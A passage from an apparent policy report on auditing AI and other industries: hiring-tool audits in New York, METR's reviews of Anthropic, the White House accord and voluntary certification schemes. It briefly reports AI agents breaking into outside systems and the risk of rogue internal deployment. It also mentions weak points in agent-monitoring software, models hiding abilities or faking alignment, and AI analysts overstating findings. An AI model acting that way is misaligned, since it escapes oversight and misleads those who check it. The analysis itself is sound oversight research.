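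Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Under rules the city's enforcement department issued in 2023, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that an employer can properly say the law doesn't cover it as long as human managers play the predominant role.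 Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Job seekers therefore can't infer a bad result when an employer publishes no audit, because there may be no result to publish.

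Auditors told Groves and colleagues, for *Auditing Work* (2024), that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense, because the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, even though auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. Selective publication would explain the gap, but the study can't rule out other causes.

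### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection of audits for *Auditing the Audits*, and the results were less favorable. Of the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. But an audit could have no ratio below 0.8 for reasons that had little to do with the tool.

Some auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few records. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. That audit was unlikely to find bias, because the scores were unrelated to race or sex. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

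Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor left some applicants out of the calculation because their race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.9. If another 200 applicants of unknown sex were all women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.75. When Gerchick and colleagues made the worst assumption of this kind for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share was 28%. These figures don't show that the tools discriminated, but they do show that a reported ratio of 0.9 doesn't rule it out.

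### Enforcement by complaint

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. At first it mostly waited for complaints, but applicants were unlikely to complain about software they didn't know an employer was using. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called its system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper (2026). When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

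The department itself reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among them, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). According to the Comptroller's own summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing.

Enforcement may be improving. The department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect a more aggressive approach. More inspections would help with employers that ignore the law, but would do little about those that use the department's own definition of a covered tool to avoid the law, unless the department also tightened that definition.

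### HireVue's audit

A company can also get a competent audit of one product and advertise it as if it covered everything the company sells. HireVue makes software that assesses job applicants from recorded interviews. In January 2021, it announced the results of an audit by the firm of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for criticising harmful algorithms. In its press release, HireVue presented the audit as showing that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

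Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and argued in Fast Company that it didn't support such a general conclusion. The audit covered only one use, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. It didn't examine the facial analysis or the predictions of job performance that critics had attacked HireVue for, although the company had already dropped facial analysis from new assessments.

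The auditor may have done everything it agreed to do, but the problem was how the client publicly described the result. An auditor can publicly correct a client's press release, but it then risks losing that client and worrying others. A frontier developer could likewise hire experts to test whether one model can help with biological weapons, and then call its products "independently audited".

Similar claims appeared under New York's law. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. They also found that JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to draw on some of the same analyses. The law allows this because employers can pool their data for an audit, but a job seeker who saw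 four clean audits might not realize that together they were closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

### Audit standards boards

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent body to decide how auditors should examine AI. Manheim and colleagues argue that any fixed standard soon goes out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to handle images, so a standard written for its first version would have missed much of what it could do by the end of 2023. A board that included developers, auditors, regulators and members of the public could keep revising the rules, as accounting boards do.

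The proposed audits would cover the company as well as the model. Auditors would examine how staff report safety problems, survey employees about risks, and check whether the company has a clear procedure for halting development. They would be suspicious of a company with no record of catching its own problems, because careful developers find faults in their own work.

Manheim and colleagues also insist that a company must be able to fail an audit. In many current reviews, testers find a dangerous behaviour, the developer trains the model not to show it, and the final report describes the corrected model. The testers have helped develop the product, and the public never learns how unsafe it was when the company submitted it. Training may also hide an ability that a clever user can still bring out. Auditors should therefore report serious problems even after the developer has fixed them. They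 could sign confidentiality agreements, but the agreements should be public so that readers know what an auditor isn't allowed to say.

Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that a board would need cooperation between countries, might compete with regulators, and would not by itself stop companies from gaining control of the rules. That danger is serious because the board would need the developers' expertise and consent. They also prefer broad principles to detailed rules, since principles adapt better to new technology. But someone has to interpret a principle, and the example of New York's employers shows the risk of leaving that to the audited party.

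Experience in other industries also suggests that standards alone don't make audits reliable. Gujarat already had numerical pollution limits and a fixed format for audit reports, and its auditors still invented readings. Accounting had a standards board for decades before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 over accounts that its auditor had approved. Congress responded by creating a separate body that inspects auditors of listed companies and can fine or ban them, although companies still choose and pay those auditors.

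A board that only wrote standards would therefore fix the first link and leave the second unchanged. Manheim and colleagues leave it to the board's future members to decide how it should be funded and whether it should accredit auditors. A board that assigned auditors, or withdrew accreditation from those whose results didn't survive a re-check, would be much closer to what worked in Gujarat, but developers would have more reason to oppose it.

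## External reviews of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers choose their own outside reviewers and decide what to show them. Few of these reviews are audits in the strict sense, because the industry has no agreed standard to check a company against. Some reviewers test a model, some criticise the company's written case that the model is safe, and a few work inside the company for weeks. A company can describe any of this work as independent review, so outsiders need to ask what the reviewers could see.

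### Four levels of access

| Kind of review | What reviewers get | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through the public interface | The product any customer can use | Harmful answers and working jailbreaks | Abilities that safety training hides; models used only inside the company |
| Testing before release | Private access to the model, often for days or weeks | Dangerous abilities, early enough to delay the release | Flaws that take longer to find or appear in a later version |
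| Review of a risk report | The company's own argument, sometimes with confidential parts | Weak reasoning and missing evidence | Facts that the company left out or got wrong |
| Embedded evaluation | Employees, internal data and internal systems | Differences between what the company says and what it does | Whatever the company withholds |

Anyone can test a model through its public interface without the company's help, so these tests are the most independent. They can prove that a model is dangerous but are much weaker evidence that it is safe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Testers who can only send questions and read answers have to guess which questions will bring out bad behaviour. Testers who can also see the model's internal calculations can use them to search for such questions systematically.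 If they can train the model further, they can check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. The paper also recommends that auditors see how the company trained and tested the model, because those records suggest where to look for problems. A company can allow much of this without handing over the model, for instance by letting auditors work on the company's computers.

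Suppose, for illustration, that testers never raise a false alarm, and that those with ordinary access recognise 40% of dangerous models. Every safe model then passes, along with 60% of the dangerous ones, so a safe model is only about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If deeper access let the testers recognise 90% of dangerous models, a safe model would be 10 times as likely to pass.

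Reviewers who test a model before release can warn the company while it can still delay the release, but they usually have to hurry. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, for an unpaid assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before it appeared in the system card, although METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, but a customer who heard only that METR had evaluated the model would probably assume the assessment was more independent than it was.

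Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers, because companies use new models internally before they sell them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours regular assessments of a whole company over tests of single models. METR had already tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents and found weaknesses, though METR judged them very hard for current models to exploit. Customers could not have discovered these weaknesses, because they never encounter the monitoring software.

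Even reviewers with access to internal records depend on the company to provide all of them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' actions. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The investigators also used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, to analyse the material. These agents left out evidence, made mistakes and stated their conclusions too confidently.

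A company may also find problems just by preparing its records for outsiders. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed and that METR had not yet read. The set contained a fourth incident in which a Claude model had broken into someone else's systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

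### Right conclusions from weak evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, and its reviews show how a company can reach a correct conclusion without good evidence for it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model was already too capable for most of the company's tests of independent work to be useful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

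METR (2026) agreed in May that the risk was very low, but rejected the argument because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

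Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR published one review of the original and another of the expected revision, and advised readers to use the first. In March, METR (2026) had also published two versions of a review of the risk of sabotage by the same model. This practice partly answers the worry of Manheim and colleagues that a final report describes only the corrected product, because readers can still see what Anthropic first submitted.

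### The October review

Anthropic published its next major report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The part on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend, relied on eight claims. These included that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

METR published its review of that part on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work relatively lightweight and said that it rested solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

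METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

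METR agrees that the risk is low, but the limits of that conclusion are more useful to a customer. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve, and Anthropic is improving them quickly. Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that their methods would have detected a higher risk. They had only the report to read, so they could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning but couldn't check whether its account of its safeguards was true.

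### The November reviews and the early-warning threshold

METR had much better access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more than it had expected. METR had deeper access than someone testing a model before release, except that it neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

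In two documents published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration.

A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version, under which a model reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model, which also carry conditions about competitors, apply only to models about this capable.

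In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this figure was probably too high, if anything, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

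In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In a stock-market filing published the same week, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already passed it.

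Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed in general terms which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

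Anthropic cut nothing from METR's October review, though it could have vetoed the whole review, but it cut a great deal from the November one. A company has more to redact when a reviewer learns more, and METR's October criticisms of a report's logic revealed few secrets. Anthropic's willingness to publish the October review unchanged is therefore weaker evidence of openness than it first appears.

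### Anthropic's terms and METR's conditions

Anthropic changed its terms for outside evaluators while these reviews were under way. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team had six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish.

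Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert enough to recognise when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model has only pretended to share its makers' aims. It also says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions with reasons.

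METR had set out its own approach a day earlier. A company may redact confidential information, but METR must be free to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. This stops a company from quietly turning a critical review into a favourable one. Readers still can't tell which way the missing evidence pointed, and METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

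Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment supports Anthropic's preference for pooled funding.

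Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive. But it helps large companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to help them use Claude, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. METR, which charges nothing, faces less of this risk.

### Whether METR is a meaningful check

Some critics also consider METR too close to Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing social ties among other reasons. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw.

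The financial argument is less direct. METR relies on donations and takes no fee, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Chan and Huamani (2026) also reported this in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Gyges adds that Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, once supported the organisation from which METR split off. METR later received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

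METR is also small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisor. Gyges thinks Amodei's comparison is so misleading that it could undermine real regulation.

Gyges wrote in mid-September, before METR published its October and November reviews, which allow a partial test of the argument. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate and drew attention to the difference between the company's public and private estimates. A reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do either. METR's ties to the company haven't stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings.

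But in May, October and November METR also agreed that the risk was low, which is the conclusion Anthropic most needs. METR may have been right. Still, criticism of a report's reasoning causes Anthropic some embarrassment, while a finding that a model was too dangerous to release could cost it billions of dollars. Anthropic may not have minded even the November estimate, since investors were about to buy its shares and might like to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's reviews are good evidence that it will criticise Anthropic, but they can't show what it would do if a release depended on its answer.

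Gyges's point about staffing is fairly sound. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person, which was enough to investigate one question in some depth but not to verify what thousands of employees do every day. For that, METR would have to use AI for most of the reading. In its own search for incidents, Anthropic used Claude to examine the 9.2 million transcripts that needed a closer look.

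The criticism that METR lacks authority is even harder to answer. METR could report that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold and what to do next. METR also relies on employees being willing to help, and they may become more cautious after OpenAI dismissed the researcher who was its technical contact for METR.

A stricter rule on conflicts of interest would exclude many qualified evaluators, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked with or befriended the developers' staff. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about both the science of evaluation and its independence. Using an accounting firm with no personal ties to Anthropic might resolve the doubts about independence but would probably worsen those about the science.

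### The White House accord

Six companies will soon have external auditors of some kind. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive the reports from all of these layers and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

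These layers resemble how banks and listed companies organise their audits. They would also fill a gap, because SaferAI's study of twelve safety frameworks had found almost no provision for internal audit. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges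 are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

The deadlines are in an awkward order. Each company writes the standards that its auditor will presumably apply, and it can hire the auditor a month before it has those standards. The board committee may also review compliance only a month after the auditor starts, when the auditor may not have reported anything, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had tested any of its controls.

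If all six companies hire an auditor on time, the fact that they did so will say nothing about which of them is careful. The contracts may say a good deal. One company could bring in a team with an employee's access for a year, and another could pay a small firm to read its policies for a fortnight, and both would have kept the promise. To judge the audits, an outsider would need to know:

- which standard the auditor applied, and who wrote it;
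- who chose and paid the auditor, what other business the two firms do together, and whether the company can end the contract early;
- whether the auditor examined models that the company uses only internally;
- whether the auditor could run its own tests, question employees in private and choose which records to see;
- what the company could cut from the report, and whether the report discloses the cuts;
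- what result would have counted as a failure, and who would have to act on it;
- when the auditor will report, and whether the public will see the original findings as well as the corrected ones.

In its November assessment, METR disclosed which weeks the assessment covered, that it took no payment and didn't try the unreleased models, and that the company redacted most of the best evidence. Readers can discount its conclusions accordingly. By contrast, the accord doesn't appear to require a company to disclose even its auditor's name.

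### Proposals for frontier AI auditing

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the institute AVERI to promote outside auditing. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that would make the depth of an audit easy to recognise. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. METR's October review would probably not reach the lowest level, because the reviewers examined a document rather than a system.

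With such a scale, a bank could ask its AI supplier for an audit at a particular level, and companies would find it harder to pass off a quick review as a thorough one. However, the level describes only how thorough the audit was, not what the auditor found. A careless company might advertise that it had an audit without disclosing the level or the findings.

Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses, look for evidence inside the companies and publish as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry could help write the standards. Outsiders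 could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from hiring a friendly one.

The two approaches suit different claims. An auditor can already test whether OpenAI keeps its training runs off the internet and how quickly it can halt one, but cannot verify that a model has no hidden aims. A certificate that it has none would be worse than an honest research report that left the question open. The accord's auditors could do useful work if they kept to claims they can test and said which others they had not assessed.

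AVERI and Cotra also differ over secrecy. AVERI accepts that much of the evidence will stay confidential, so the public has to trust the auditor. Cotra concedes that complete openness isn't possible, but wants readers to be able to form their own view. The redactions in November show that this depends on the company's consent.

A company could reduce the problem by giving a second team the same access and letting it say publicly whether it agrees with the first. Engineers did something similar in Gujarat when they repeated the auditors' readings. The second team would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company would have to trust a few more people with its secrets. But Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because competitors might use it, which is no reason to withhold it from another evaluator who has promised not to reveal it.

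## Certificates and industry codes of conduct

Few customers will read an outside review of an AI company, but many ask their suppliers for certificates, because they can quickly check whether a company has one. Some companies also point to their membership of an industry group, which may not have examined them. Such schemes are only a few years old in AI, but older industries have had them for decades, and researchers have measured whether the companies that joined were better than the rest.

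### Who joins, and what joining changes

Members of a voluntary scheme can differ from other companies for two reasons. Companies that are better or worse than average may be more likely to join (selection), and joining may change what a company does (treatment).

Suppose certified companies average four security breaches a year and uncertified ones average six. The certified companies may always have averaged four, in which case the certificate changed nothing. Or the scheme may have attracted companies with unusually many breaches, averaging eight a year, and its requirements halved that number. A customer choosing a supplier may not care which is true, but a government deciding whether to promote the scheme needs to know.

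A respectable label often helps a company with a poor reputation more than a company that customers already trust. If the label is also easy to get, it may mostly attract companies with poor reputations, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Researchers usually separate selection from treatment by following companies over time. If members improve faster after joining than similar non-members do in the same years, the scheme probably helped. Researchers can also look for an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its conduct. For instance, if certifiers in one region happened to charge half as much, researchers could compare companies there with companies elsewhere. Random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be better still, but companies decide whether to join a voluntary scheme.

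### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

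Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but no required results. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

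King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of its size making the same products. The firms that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, were larger and better known than the others, and polluted more than was normal for their line of business.

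In the simplest comparison, members of Responsible Care reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after joining, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that test depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, as membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study found no sign that the code helped, though it doesn't prove that the code made firms worse. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement that it might well have made without the code.

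The code may have done more to reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran used an instrumental variable to correct for selection and estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about 69%. The two results are compatible, because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. A company therefore has more reason to follow advice on preventing explosions. By the same reasoning, an AI code might do more to prevent the theft of models, which would badly hurt the developer, than to prevent harm to people who aren't the developer's customers.

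Responsible Care later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to the research that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. His summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, gives the rates as 5.4% for certified sites and 2.5% for the rest. He checked more than 500,000 popular sites against SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots tested downloads for spyware and entered new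 email addresses into forms to see which attracted spam. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Since few of the sites had a seal, these figures give a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, which is below 1, so the seal was evidence against a site. It was weak evidence in practice, because about 95% of certified sites were fine, but a customer who chose sites by the seal would have done slightly worse than one who ignored it.

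TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. Certification can improve sites a little and still leave them worse than average if the worst sites are the most eager to apply. TRUSTe's standards also concerned the use of personal information, so a site could follow them and still offer a download containing spyware. Few visitors would have known that the seal didn't cover downloads.

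Edelman (2006) blamed the certifiers' incentives, because they were paid for each certificate they issued and got nothing for rejecting an applicant. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had also failed to carry out promised annual re-checks more than 1,000 times, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman judged in an earlier version of the paper that it had a little positive value. The difference suggests that adverse selection depends on how easily a bad applicant can pass.

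### ISO 14001, a more favourable result

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. To earn a certificate, a facility reviews its environmental practices, makes a plan, assigns responsibilities and sets up a way to correct problems. It doesn't have to keep pollution below any particular level, or even prove that it obeys the law. The first audit and the preparation for it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, and auditors return every year.

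Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American facilities that had to follow clean-air rules, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in breach of the rules, as judged by government regulators. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year.

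Potoski and Prakash then tried to remove the effect of selection. They estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, based on its earlier record, size, number of past inspections and other factors. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to join. After adjusting for this likelihood, they estimated that certification reduced the time in breach by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. If they are right, certified facilities would have had worse records than the rest without certification, and its effect more than made up for this adverse selection.

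Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. Part of the adjustment assumes that a facility's emissions affect its legal record only by changing how likely it is to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that clean-air law mostly specifies equipment and procedures rather than amounts of pollution. That is reasonable, but a badly run plant could easily have both high emissions and poor paperwork. They report that the result didn't depend on this assumption, and several other statistical models gave similar results. Lim cites earlier and later studies that also associated ISO 14001 with lower emissions, but considers the research on voluntary programmes inconclusive.

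Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, because managers and regulators repeatedly told them the audits discouraged shirking. They also think the management system helped facilities that had been breaking rules out of ignorance. They don't claim ISO 14001 would have worked without strict environmental law.

### The nuclear operators' institute

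The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most demanding of these schemes. American nuclear companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Teams of inspectors, many borrowed from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. At a private yearly meeting, INPO's president reveals all the grades to the companies' chief executives. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain the grade during the meeting.

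INPO has no legal power, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) observed, but it can still put pressure on companies. It described its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO can appeal to a company's board of directors and ultimately suspend the company's membership. It shares its evaluations with the industry's mutual insurer, so a bad grade can raise a plant's premiums. If a company fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the regulator hears about it.

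The best-known case shows how much INPO relied on that regulator. Starting in December 1984, INPO inspectors complained about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators were sleeping on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy them, and the problems continued until the Commission ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

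Nuclear companies have an unusually strong interest in each other's safety. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that the companies accepted INPO because any one company's actions affect them all. Some of that effect is financial, because federal law requires every reactor owner to help pay for a major accident at any plant, at a cost of more than $100 million per reactor. Devanney, who writes a blog critical of nuclear regulation, says that the owners insure one another and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

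American nuclear plants have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since the 1980s, but nobody can say how much of the decline is due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American nuclear operator is a member, so researchers have no comparison group, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

INPO is also nearly useless to the public as evidence of a plant's safety. Membership doesn't distinguish one plant from another, and INPO keeps its grades secret because it believes that staff wouldn't speak frankly otherwise. GAO also found that over two years the Commission had decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

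### What the better schemes had, and whether AI has it

| Scheme | Who checked the members | What a bad member could lose | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | The members themselves | Membership, in theory | Emissions fell no faster than at other firms; accidents probably fell |
| TRUSTe's seal, 2000s | A certifier paid by the website | The seal | Certified sites were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
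| ISO 14001 | An outside auditor, every year | The certificate | Probably less time in breach of clean-air rules |
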